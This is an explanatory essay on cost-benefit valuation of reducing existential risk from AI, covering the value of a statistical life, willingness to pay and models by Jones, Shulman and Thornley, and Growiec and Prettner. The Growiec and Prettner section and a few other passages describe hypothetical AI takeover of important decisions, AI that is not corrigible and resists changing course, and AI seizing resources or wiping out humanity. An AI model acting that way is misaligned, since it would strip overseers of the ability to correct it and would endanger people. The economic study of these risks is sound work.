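# Willingness to Pay for AI Risk Reduction and the Value of Future Generations

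## How cost-benefit analysis values a risk of death

Cost-benefit analysis is a way of judging a public policy by adding up its gains and losses in money. Governments apply it to rules on air pollution, road design, medicines and consumer products, and much of what they count is a lower risk of early death. *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), cites a review of 115 major US federal regulations in which lower mortality risk made up 70% of total benefits.

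More recently, some economists and philosophers have applied the same method to the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems could kill a large part or all of humanity. Under this method, a government programme that lowers the chance of such a catastrophe is worth what people would pay for it. Economists can estimate what people alive today would pay for the added safety. People who might be born in later centuries may also have a great deal at stake, but they cannot pay or answer surveys.

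### Willingness to pay and the value of a statistical life

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up to obtain a benefit, such as a lower risk of death. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would take as compensation for a loss or a risk. A cyclist who would spend at most $80 on a helmet has a WTP of $80 for the protection. A roofer who would need at least an extra $1,000 a year to switch to a more dangerous site has a WTA of $1,000 a year for the added risk. People's wealth limits their WTP but not their WTA, so the two measures can differ widely when the stakes are large.

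The value of a statistical life (VSL) is WTP for a small cut in the risk of death divided by the size of the cut:

VSL = WTP ÷ reduction in risk

If 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year from some hazard, on average one of them will die of it. If each would pay $1,000 to remove the hazard, the group would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death. Dividing one person's $1,000 by the 0.0001 risk gives the same $10 million.

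The $10 million figure is a rate of exchange between money and small risks of death. None of these people has offered to die for that sum or said what they would pay to save a particular neighbour from certain death. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), stresses this and notes that the agency's rules typically change a person's risk by at most 1 in 1,000 a year. EPA once proposed to drop the phrase "value of a statistical life" (VSL) because it sounded like a demand that people choose between their money and their life. The proposed replacement would have stated the value per one-in-a-million risk, so a VSL of $10 million would have become $10.

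### Wages, purchases and surveys

Economists infer these numbers either from what people actually buy, earn or accept (revealed preference) or from their answers to survey questions about hypothetical payments or choices (stated preference).

Most revealed-preference work uses wages. If two jobs are alike except that one pays $1,000 more a year and kills one more worker in every 10,000, its workers together receive an extra $10 million for each additional expected death. Real jobs differ in many other ways, so researchers regress wages on the fatality risk of each worker's industry or occupation, controlling for factors such as education, experience and union membership. The coefficient on risk gives the wage premium. Estimates can vary widely with the regression specification. The OECD's *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation* describes an Australian study by Reynolds, Nahm and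 MacMillan (2022) in which one model gave a VSL of A$9.7 million and another gave A$34.9 million. The method also covers only people of working age, deals mainly with sudden accidents, and may give misleading estimates if workers misjudge the risks they face.

People also buy safety directly, through products such as smoke alarms, helmets and safer cars. Analysts assume that consumers keep buying protection until the last bit is worth just what it costs. Bishop and colleagues (2024), whose work the OECD summarises, applied this idea to US house prices. They estimated that a 67-year-old could cut the yearly risk of death by 0.1 percentage points for less than $3,453 a year, and an 87-year-old for less than $629. Dividing these amounts by 0.001 gives a VSL below about $3.5 million at age 67 and below about $630,000 at age 87, far lower than the estimates from wages.

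In surveys, researchers can describe a risk to people explicitly. In a contingent valuation study, they might describe a city of 10,000 where a new measure would prevent one early death a year, then ask respondents the most they would pay for it, or whether they would vote for it at a stated price. If the price varies across respondents, researchers can estimate WTP from the share who say yes. In a discrete choice experiment, respondents choose repeatedly between programmes that differ in cost, risk, cause of death and timing. Both methods can cover people outside the labour market and hazards that no market prices, such as an AI catastrophe, for which nobody earns a wage premium. Their weakness is that the payments are hypothetical. One check on the answers is whether respondents will pay nearly three times as much for a risk reduction three times as large.

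US agencies have historically relied on wages and other market evidence, while European governments have relied on surveys. Part of the reason is probably that the United States has a Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries. According to *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, estimates that use this census avoid many of the biases in other VSL estimates. Norway and Denmark ran national surveys in 2012 and 2016 to set their official values. US agencies now draw on both kinds of study, though EPA's default value still comes from 21 wage studies and only five surveys.

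OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* assembles more than 4,000 estimates from 277 studies in 49 countries. Its closing chapter, *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, finds no significant difference between results from surveys and those from market data. It recommends a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $8.5 million for the United States and $8.4 million for the European Union.

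### What US agencies use now

The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025 (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021). For the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million and a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million.

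Both numbers are updates of older estimates. HHS started with the $9.0 million midpoint from a literature review, at 2013 prices and incomes, and raised it by about 55% for inflation and income growth. DOT started with $9.1 million for 2012. Doubts about the original studies therefore still apply, and the top of HHS's own range is more than three times the bottom.

EPA's default value of a statistical life is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which its analysts are supposed to update to the year of the analysis. But in January 2026, the agency stopped assigning a dollar value to the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026), its stated reason was that past practice had given the public "false precision and confidence". Most of the mortality benefits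 in US regulation had come from cleaner air.

Writers on AI risk tend to use a lower, rounder number. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts with $10 million, about 30% below the current DOT and HHS figures, in its model of how much national income to spend on AI safety.

### From payments to a verdict

Costs and benefits seldom fall in the same year, so analysts convert each into a present value: the sum today that they treat as equivalent to it. They divide the later amount by one plus the discount rate, once for every year of delay. At 3% a year, a benefit of $10 million that arrives in 30 years has a present value of

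$10 million ÷ 1.03³⁰ ≈ $4.1 million

Economists disagree about the discount rate. They often derive it from the Ramsey rule, a formula that combines a preference for earlier welfare with expected economic growth. Discounting makes a large difference even within one lifetime. A 40-year-old American can expect to live 40.7 more years, which Kearsley converts to 23.1 discounted years at a 3% rate and 13.7 at 7%. HHS divides $14.1 million by the 23.1 years to value a year of life at about $611,000.

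Once all benefits and costs are in present values, the analyst compares the totals. If benefits exceed costs, the policy passes the compensation test, meaning that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Suppose the 10,000 residents in the earlier example gain safety worth $10 million and a factory owner bears the $8 million cost. The residents could pay the owner $8 million and still be $2 million better off. The policy passes the test even if they never pay the owner, and EPA acknowledges that the test does not account for how gains and losses are distributed among people.

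The result also depends on standing, the economists' term for whose gains and losses the analysis counts. A US appraisal that gave standing only to Americans would leave out more than nine-tenths of the people threatened by a worldwide catastrophe. Even when everyone has standing, they do not all count equally, because WTP rises with income. The OECD puts the VSL at $2.7 million for the world as a whole but about $1 million for low- and middle-income countries. By default, it recommends using different national values even when a policy affects many countries, but it allows a common value in some cases, such as within the European Union.

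### Three outcomes and their odds

"AI catastrophe" can refer to at least three things, and a VSL handles them very differently.

An event might kill billions of people but leave survivors who rebuild. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, set their threshold for a global catastrophe at 5 billion deaths. Extinction would kill everyone and prevent all later births. Jones, in an interview with Gilson (2026), said this could happen if somebody used AI to engineer a lethal virus or if a superintelligent system wiped out humanity, perhaps without malice. Disempowerment is a lasting loss of human control over the future, though people may remain alive.

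If the analyst counts only deaths, extinction is barely worse than an event that a few thousand people survive, and disempowerment without deaths counts for nothing, so its harm would need to be valued separately. Many writers instead group outcomes by whether they are existential catastrophes, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could otherwise achieve. Disempowerment can meet that definition, but five billion deaths followed by a full recovery would not.

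Expert estimates of the odds mostly concern existential catastrophe or something close to it. Shulman and Thornley collect several. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020) put the risk from AI at 10% over a century, multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. Joseph Carlsmith (2021) put it above 10% by 2070. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median answer was 5%. A larger survey by Grace and colleagues (2024), which Jones cites, covered more than 2,500 AI researchers and found medians of 5% or 10%, depending on the question, with means above 10%. The higher means suggest that a minority of respondents gave much higher estimates than the typical respondent.

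As Shulman and Thornley paraphrase it, the 2022 question was about the probability that AI causes human extinction or humanity's permanent and severe disempowerment. A researcher who expects everyone to die could give the same answer as one who expects everyone to live on without control of the future. A VSL calculation requires the probability of death alone, which can't be determined from the 5% figure. Shulman and Thornley also relay a warning that researchers' answers in an earlier survey shifted implausibly with small changes of phrasing. These estimates are informed guesses about an unprecedented event, and the most recent dates from 2024.

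Turning such a guess into a personal risk requires a few more assumptions. Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's 10% for AI with 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, which gives at least 17% over a century. Spread evenly, that is about 1.85% a decade. If a catastrophe kills at least 5 billion out of 9 billion people, the average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe during the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The same calculation for AI alone gives around 0.6%. This estimate assumes that every existential catastrophe kills people on that scale, which Ord's definition does not require, and that the coming decade is as dangerous as later ones. Shulman and Thornley mention that the most dangerous period for AI could come later.

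### Who is missing from the sample

Every value of a statistical life (VSL) is based on somebody's payment. Wage studies cover adults with jobs, and market studies cover people with money to spend. The method is harder to apply to children. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission told its analysts to test the effect of valuing risks to minors at twice the adult rate. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026, objecting in its Federal Register notice (2026) that the underlying evidence came from a handful of surveys, including some in which parents in Milan and Orlando answered on their children's behalf.

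Analysts can impute a value to the deaths of people not yet born. HHS projects that its central VSL will reach $15.6 million in 2035, and an analyst can apply that figure to any death in that year, including the death of a child not yet conceived. But this assumes that the child will exist. Extinction would also prevent births, and no wage premium or safety purchase includes a price for that. Adding up what people would pay therefore gives no value to lives that would never begin, unless someone now alive is willing to pay for them.

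## What present people's own survival would justify spending on AI risk

An appraisal that counts only people now alive can still support a lot of spending on AI safety, because extinction would kill them too. At a VSL of $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to the average American. Jones points out that this is more than a year of US output per person, which is about $85,000. The sum can exceed a year's output because it protects decades of remaining life. Spread over 20 years, the $100,000 comes to $5,000 per person a year, or between 5% and 6% of gross domestic product (GDP).

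The $100,000 is what people would pay to remove the whole risk, and nobody can offer them that. How much to spend depends on how much risk each dollar removes, which nobody has measured.

### A model of how much to spend

Jones imagines one representative person who divides income y between consumption c and spending x on mitigation, meaning anything that lowers the risk from AI. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI either kills everyone, with probability δ(x), or the danger is over. The more the person spends, the lower δ is. The person chooses x to maximise

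u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c = y − x

Here u is the utility, or well-being, from consumption, V is the utility of life after the period, and β is a discount factor. V can include a term for later generations, but Jones sets that term to zero in his main results.

Spending one more dollar costs the person u′(c), the utility of the last dollar of consumption. It also lowers the risk of death by −δ′(x), and the life at stake is worth βV. At the best level of spending the cost and the gain are equal:

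u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Economists call this the first-order condition. Writing s for the share of income that goes to mitigation, it can be rearranged as

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × (value of remaining life ÷ yearly consumption)

The elasticity η is the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1%. Average US consumption is about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. For a quick lower bound on the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk, Jones assumes a risk of 1% and an elasticity of 0.01, which he supports only by saying it "seems plausible". Multiplying 0.01 × 1% × 180 gives a bound of about 1.8%.

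A fuller answer needs a formula for how risk falls with spending. Jones uses

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−kx)

In his baseline, the risk without mitigation, δ₀, is 1%, and spending can remove at most a share φ of it, which he sets at one half. He sets k by asking what share ξ of the avoidable risk would disappear if the country spent its entire GDP on mitigation for one year, and his baseline answer is also one half. So the first year's worth of GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, the second lowers it to 0.625%, and no amount of money brings it below 0.5%. If the period lasts T years, k is roughly ξT.

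Putting this formula into the first-order condition gives

e^(kx) = k × φδ₀βV ÷ u′(c)

When x is small, e^(kx) is close to 1 + kx, and u′(c) is close to what it would be with no spending at all. If income is set to 1, so that x is also the share s, the solution is then

s ≈ φδ₀βV ÷ u′(y) − 1 ÷ (ξT)

The first term is WTP to remove all the avoidable risk, in years of GDP. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have 30 left when the danger arrives, so Jones cuts the value of life by a quarter. Discounting at 1% a year then brings that value to about 120 years of consumption, so WTP is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.60. The second term adjusts for effectiveness and equals 1 ÷ (0.5 × 10) = 0.20. Subtracting it from the first gives 0.40, or 40% of GDP every year for a decade.

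Solving the equation exactly gives 15.8% rather than the shortcut's 40%, because the shortcut is accurate only for small amounts of spending. Spending 40% of GDP for ten years adds up to four years' worth of GDP, which would halve the avoidable risk four times and leave one-sixteenth of it. The last dollar would then reduce risk one-sixteenth as much as the first, whereas the shortcut assumes one-third as much. Using the exact formula for risk lowers the answer to about 21%. The rest of the drop occurs because people who give up a large part of their income miss each further dollar more. At 40%, a dollar of consumption would matter nearly three times as much as it does now. The shortcut is much more accurate for a risk of 0.5%, where it gives 10% and the exact answer is 8.3%.

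### How far the answer moves

Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Remaining risk, % | Share of avoidable risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67 | 67% |
| Risk without mitigation is 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 | 44% |
| Risk without mitigation is 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 | 80% |
| Only 20% of the risk is avoidable | 5.9 | 0.93 | 33% |
| 80% of the risk is avoidable | 20.8 | 0.39 | 76% |
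| A year's GDP removes 20% of avoidable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 | 15% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of avoidable risk | 12.5 | 0.57 | 87% |
| VSL is $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 | 44% |
| VSL is $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62 | 75% |
| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78 | 44% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 | 76% |

Spending falls below the baseline when mitigation is less effective, because there is less reason to spend money that does little. It also falls when mitigation is more effective, because less money is enough.

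Jones ran 10 million Monte Carlo simulations. Each one drew a risk between 0% and 2%, an avoidable share between 0% and 100%, a value of ξ between 0 and 0.99, a VSL between $5 million and $15 million and a period between 5 and 20 years, with every value in a range equally likely. With no weight on future people, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of runs, at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, and between the two in under 2%, so small budgets were rarely optimal. When he let the risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8%.

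The best amount to spend is zero when ξT × WTP is less than 1. In the baseline, this product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.60 = 3. It would be 0.6 if mitigation were five times less effective, and 0.3 if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%. In either case, the person should spend nothing.

These results come from a March 2025 draft, and Jones presented the same baseline and simulation averages in August. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), repeats the draft's headline numbers and its conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. The only substantive change is that the abstract places the danger within "the next decade or two" instead of the next decade. In January 2026, Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

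### A check on the baseline

The baseline seems inconsistent with the VSL it uses. Spending a full year's GDP would cost about $85,000 per person and lower the risk by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. A person with a VSL of $10 million would reject both options.

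The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The period lasts ten years, and all ten years of spending go toward lowering the risk, but the equation subtracts only one year of lost consumption. If the person has to pay for all ten years, remaining life is worth about 12 periods of consumption instead of 120, and the test for zero spending gives 0.3 instead of 3. The best baseline budget is then zero, because even the first dollar returns only about 40 cents. The quick lower bound drops from 1.8% of GDP to 0.18%. The simulations use the same equation, so their 8.1% average is probably also much too high.

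This doesn't affect the $100,000 figure, which needs only a VSL and a risk. The same calculation can test any budget. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years costs about $8,500 per person, so it pays for itself if it lowers the risk of death by 0.085 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.915%. With Jones's baseline effectiveness, it would achieve a little over a third of that reduction. But he set the effectiveness by asking what an entire year's GDP would do, which is weak evidence of what the first few billion dollars would do. If some useful safety work is cheap and still unfunded, early spending could easily do two or three times better than his formula implies.

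### The Covid-19 comparison

Jones also compares AI risk to the Covid-19 pandemic in the United States. The disease killed about 0.3% of the population, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP as they cut back on work, travel and shopping. He suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile if experts think AI is at least as dangerous.

The comparison shows that a rich country will accept a large loss when many people might die, but it is less useful for setting a budget because the 4% was lost over a short emergency, while Jones's model has people paying every year for a decade. Scaling the 4% up from a 0.3% risk to a 1% risk gives about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year over ten years. That is close to Jones's 1% conclusion and far below 15.8%.

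It is also unclear that 4% was the right amount, and Jones says there is "little sense" that it was optimal. He, Hall and Klenow had earlier estimated that Americans would have paid 28% of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming it would kill 0.44% of them. The gap could mean that people spent too little, or that lockdowns could not have prevented most of the deaths at any price.

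Judith Chevalier, an economist who commented on the paper, points out in *Existential AI risk* (2025) that people who stayed at home during Covid-19 mostly protected themselves, and governments that paid for vaccines could give them to their own citizens first. A country that makes AI safer protects everyone else just as much, so each country has a reason to wait for others to pay. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, adds in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that the deaths from Covid-19 and the costs of avoiding them were both easy to identify, while for AI neither is. Lashkari suggests climate change as another comparison. Its trends are more predictable, and the United States spends between 0.6% and 1.2% of GDP on mitigation and prevention.

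### A $400 billion programme

Shulman and Thornley start with a list of measures a government could fund against pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and ask whether it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. They expect the list to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade, and the items they price come to about $320 billion. Most of that would go to pandemic defence, including more than $10 billion a year for a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater. Research on AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion, about 3% of the $320 billion.

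They assume that the whole programme would lower the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, the average American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points. The rest is arithmetic:

- 0.055% × 330 million Americans = 181,500 expected deaths avoided
- 181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion
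- $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

The $7 million is the bottom of the range the Department of Transportation used for 2021, and 7% is the highest discount rate they found in federal guidance. They also assume the government pays the full cost at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years. Even so, the programme's benefit is worth $646 billion, which exceeds its $400 billion cost.

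Some of that benefit would go to people born during the decade. Using population projections and life tables, Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the American years of life saved in 2035 would belong to people who were already alive in 2025. Their share of the benefit is about $517 billion, so the programme passes the cost-benefit test even if only their benefit is counted.

For people now alive, the programme's benefits exceed its cost only narrowly, since it would break even if it lowered the risk by 0.077 percentage points instead of 0.1. Shulman and Thornley think it more realistic to assume a VSL of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a cut of 0.5 percentage points, which give a benefit of about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. But a cut that large means that $400 billion would remove more than a quarter of the decade's 1.85% risk.

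To defend the smaller cut, they imagine a huge number of worlds that match everything we know about ours and differ in what we are unsure of. They claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds, and call this "a low bar". It may well be, but the thought experiment only restates the 0.1 points. They have better evidence for pandemics than for AI, which has no comparable historical record. A pandemic as bad as Covid-19 seems to come about once a century and cost the United States perhaps $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance by 0.2 points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect the pandemic measures to cost.

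On the cautious assumptions above, spending $10 billion on the AI part of the programme is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 chance in 65,000. Someone who thinks safety research is mostly wasted could still accept that it would have this effect. This is a good argument for spending billions, but a much weaker one for spending 1% of GDP.

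### AI that people cannot correct

In Jones's model the danger comes once, and whoever survives it is safe. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider dangers that could arrive much later. They split the probability of disaster into four parts: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (p₁), that it takes over the important decisions (p₂), that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃), and that its goals are good at first but nobody can correct them later (p₄). Together these give

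p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each probability is one half, the total is about 19%. Two-thirds of that comes from AI with bad goals from the start and one-third from AI that nobody can correct.

Growiec and Prettner call an AI corrigible if its goals can change as people learn more about what is good for them. An AI that is not corrigible might run the economy well for decades while some pollutant builds up, and then resist changing course because that would conflict with its existing goals. In one version of their model, the yearly hazard rate for extinction rises with the logarithm of consumption, and the AI does nothing to lower it. Extinction is then eventually certain, though people may live very well in the meantime.

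They ask how much a benevolent planner would pay to reduce the risk to zero. If AI kills everyone as soon as it takes over, no benefit offsets the loss, so the planner would always prefer a world without the takeover. If extinction comes later, faster growth in the meantime might make up for it, depending on how much the planner discounts later welfare and how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

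Growiec and Prettner measure the second with a number θ. When θ is above 1, which they think most realistic, consumption can raise people's wellbeing only up to a ceiling. If θ is 2 and people already consume ten times what they need to survive, they are at 90% of that ceiling. A planner who expected them to stay there should accept at most a 10% chance of extinction, even in return for unlimited wealth. When θ is 1 there is no ceiling, and a planner might accept a two-in-three chance of extinction to make everyone a hundred times richer.

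They find that when θ is above 1, the planner would pay large amounts to remove the risk and might prefer to do without the technology if some risk must remain. When θ is 1 or below, the planner may take the gamble but would still pay a great deal to improve the odds.

These results only partly concern the survival of people now alive, because Growiec and Prettner's planner adds up welfare over all future time. If welfare is steady, about 14% of the total lies more than 40 years ahead at a 5% discount rate, and 92% at 0.2%, the lowest rate they use. A high WTP at 0.2% therefore mostly reflects the interests of people not yet born. This is especially true of AI that people cannot correct. If it causes extinction in 150 years, nobody alive today will die of it, so it adds nothing to a calculation based on present people's VSL. Because the planner pays to remove the risk completely, the resulting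 WTP is a ceiling on spending, like the $100,000. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety, but that conclusion also depends on the spending reducing the risk.

### Where the risk estimates come from

Jones can call his baseline risk of 1% conservative because the typical AI researcher in the survey he cites gave 5% or 10%, but he does not derive the 1% from the survey or from anything else. Lashkari also doubts the survey, because people are bad at judging small probabilities and their answers depend on how easily they can picture the event. Lashkari quotes two critics of the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, thinks many of the questions presuppose that extinction is the thing to worry about. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt objects that people who already believed in the danger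 paid for the survey and wrote it.

Who paid for the survey does not show that its answers are wrong, but other forecasts show how little agreement there is. Growiec and Prettner list estimates from below 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, through 0.38% for a group of forecasters with strong track records, to above 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about AI. These estimates may not all refer to the same outcome or period. With a VSL of $10 million, removing a 0.38% risk is worth $38,000 per person and removing a 0.01% risk is worth $1,000. Even the smaller amount adds up to $340 billion for the United States. The justified budget therefore depends heavily on the risk estimate, but only people who put the risk close to zero can use their estimate to reject all spending.

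Lashkari also raises the possibility that a government should not average such different estimates. If it is averse to ambiguity, it might plan for the worst probability it finds credible, which would usually mean spending more. He adds that information about the danger will keep arriving while people decide how far to adopt AI. A model with a single decision leaves out the option of spending a little now to find out what works and more later if the danger turns out to be real.

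### What a dollar of safety spending buys

Estimates of how much spending would lower the risk differ at least as much as estimates of the risk itself. In Jones's baseline, the first $100 billion would lower the risk by about 0.0012 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumption is that each $100 billion lowers it by 0.025 points, about 20 times Jones's figure, and their preferred assumption is about 100 times Jones's figure. Their spending covers three kinds of catastrophe and goes to measures they chose for being cheap, so one would expect a better return. None of these numbers comes from observing how spending changed the risk.

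Jones said in August 2025 that spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, is easy to justify. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers every American's risk of death by at least 0.003 percentage points. The reduction is easily large enough on Shulman and Thornley's assumption, but less than half of what is needed on Jones's own baseline.

Lashkari questions the 0.01 elasticity in Jones's quick calculation. He notes that it implies a best budget of about $1,000 per person, while the full model gives 16% of $86,000, or nearly $14,000. Most of the difference comes from the assumed effectiveness of spending, because the full baseline uses an elasticity of 0.275, more than 27 times the first guess. Jones's simulations allow for spending to fail, since the effectiveness parameter ξ can be close to zero, and this happens in many of the runs where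 he finds that people should spend nothing. But he treats all values of ξ between 0 and 0.99 as equally likely, which is also a guess and puts the average near one half.

Nobody knows exactly what the money would pay for. Jones ended his talk by asking which strategies would work, and mentioned slowing AI development, safety research, and building only narrow systems, such as those for medical research. Lashkari observes that most published proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast AI develops. But in the model, income grows at the same rate whatever people spend on safety. If safety measures delay useful AI, the lost income, and perhaps the lost medical advances, are part of their cost.

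The economist Joshua Gans, who heard the paper at a conference, thinks the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically, and that this will not happen because AI is worth too much. AI's value also leads him to question the danger. In the usual story, as he tells it, a superintelligent AI kills people because they threaten its existence, and he argues that people who profit from an AI have no reason to threaten it.

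That reply deals with only one way things could go wrong. Growiec and Prettner describe an AI that takes energy and materials people need because it has other uses for them, whether or not anyone threatens it. A lethal virus that somebody makes with AI does not involve the AI's motives, and Gans agrees that misuse by people deserves more attention. His point about slowing down is harder to answer. If he is right that only slowing down works, most of the cost of safety is the value of the AI that people would have to wait for, and neither Jones nor Shulman and Thornley include that in their calculations.

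## From small individual risks to the death of everyone

The VSL in these calculations comes from small risks that people face separately. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* uses a 1 in 10,000 reduction in a person's yearly risk of death as an example of what a policy typically achieves. An AI risk of 1% is a hundred times larger, and the people it threatens would all die together.

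### When the risk is large

Someone who would pay $1,000 to remove a 0.01% risk might not pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk. The first $1,000 might come out of restaurant meals and the last out of rent. Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, measured how much this matters. They assumed that a year's utility from consumption c is

u(c) = ū − 1 ÷ c

where ū is a constant that sets how much better life is than death. If consumption halves, one more dollar is worth four times as much. For a Covid-19 death rate of 0.81%, multiplying the risk by the value of the victims' remaining years gave a WTP of 70.5% of a year's consumption. The exact answer was 41.3%.

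The same function works for AI. Let X be the straight-line product, VSL × risk. The last dollar of consumption adds 1 ÷ c² to utility, so removing the risk is worth X ÷ c². Paying an amount P costs 1 ÷ (c − P) − 1 ÷ c. WTP is the P that makes these equal:

WTP = X × c ÷ (c + X)

The same steps give WTA:

WTA = X × c ÷ (c − X)

The table uses a VSL of $10 million and Jones's figure of $56,000 for yearly consumption. Spreading the payment over 20 years means replacing c with 20c, which ignores interest and deaths from other causes.

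| Risk | VSL × risk | WTP, paid in one year | WTP, paid over 20 years | WTA, received in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $980 | $999 | $1,020 |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $8,500 | $9,900 | $12,200 |
| 0.5% | $50,000 | $26,400 | $47,900 | $467,000 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $35,900 | $91,800 | No sum is enough |
| 10% | $1,000,000 | $53,000 | $528,000 | No sum is enough |

At 0.01%, the level of risk VSL was designed for, all the amounts agree to within about 2%. At 1%, the $100,000 is roughly right for someone who can pay over two decades, but nearly three times too high for someone who must pay within a year. A country is somewhere in between because, as Hall and colleagues point out, it can cut investment instead of consumption, which postpones part of the loss.

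This correction matters much less for actual programmes, because they remove only part of the risk. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme lowers the average American's risk by 0.055 percentage points, a reduction worth $5,500 at a VSL of $10 million. The exact WTP is about $5,000, even if people pay it all in one year.

WTA rises much faster than WTP as the risk grows, because wealth limits only what a person can pay. With this utility function, extra consumption can raise a year's utility by at most 1 ÷ c, so no amount of money received in one year can make up for a risk above 0.56%. Spreading the money over 20 years raises that threshold to about 11%, provided the person is sure to live long enough to collect it.

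The choice between the two measures depends on who holds the rights. An appraisal that uses WTP treats safety as something people must buy. If people are entitled not to be put in danger, AI developers would have to buy their consent, and WTA is the right measure. The two measures differ by $40 for a 0.01% risk, but for a 1% risk the choice between them could decide whether anyone may impose the risk at all.

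### Would people really pay that much?

Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of covid-19*, did a similar calculation for a person with $60,000, starting from evidence on how the VSL changes with income. If the VSL rises in proportion to wealth, this person would pay $990 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000, over $9,000 for 1 in 1,000 and over $48,000 for 1 in 100. The value per expected death avoided falls from $9.9 million for the smallest risk to $9.2 million and then $4.9 million for the largest.

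Hammitt finds the $48,000 implausible. American households with about that income spend around $54,000 a year in total, including $18,600 on housing and $7,200 on food. One explanation is that people will spend only a limited part of their budget on safety, however large the risk. If that limit is 20% of income, both his estimates and those in the table are far too high for large risks.

He also considers that the model may be right and people would ruin themselves financially to stay alive. More than 60% of personal bankruptcies in the United States have been attributed to medical spending. In a survey by Shrime and colleagues (2018), Americans imagined having a fatal disease and chose between treatments with different chances of cure and of bankruptcy. On average, they valued an increase in the chance of cure five times as much as an equal increase in the chance of avoiding bankruptcy.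 But a patient with a fatal disease has a much more immediate reason to pay than a healthy person who hears that AI might kill everyone.

A high risk of death can also raise the VSL, since people who will probably die have less reason to save their money. Economists call this the dead-anyway effect. Hammitt calculates that if a person's chance of surviving fell from 99% to 50%, a VSL of $10 million could rise to as much as $19.8 million. For AI, the effect matters mainly to people who think catastrophe is likely, because a 10% risk would raise the VSL by at most about 11%.

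Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, expect people to pay much more than the value of a statistical life (VSL) to avoid certain death. Few people could pay that much, because the VSL estimates they cite average about seven times a person's lifetime consumption. The claim therefore better describes the compensation people would demand to accept death. Martin and Pindyck also warn that applying a VSL to a whole population can give a total larger than 40 years of GDP. At $10 million per life, the total for all Americans is almost 120 years of US GDP. That total is useful only when an analyst multiplies it by a small change in risk.

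### The same expected deaths, all at once

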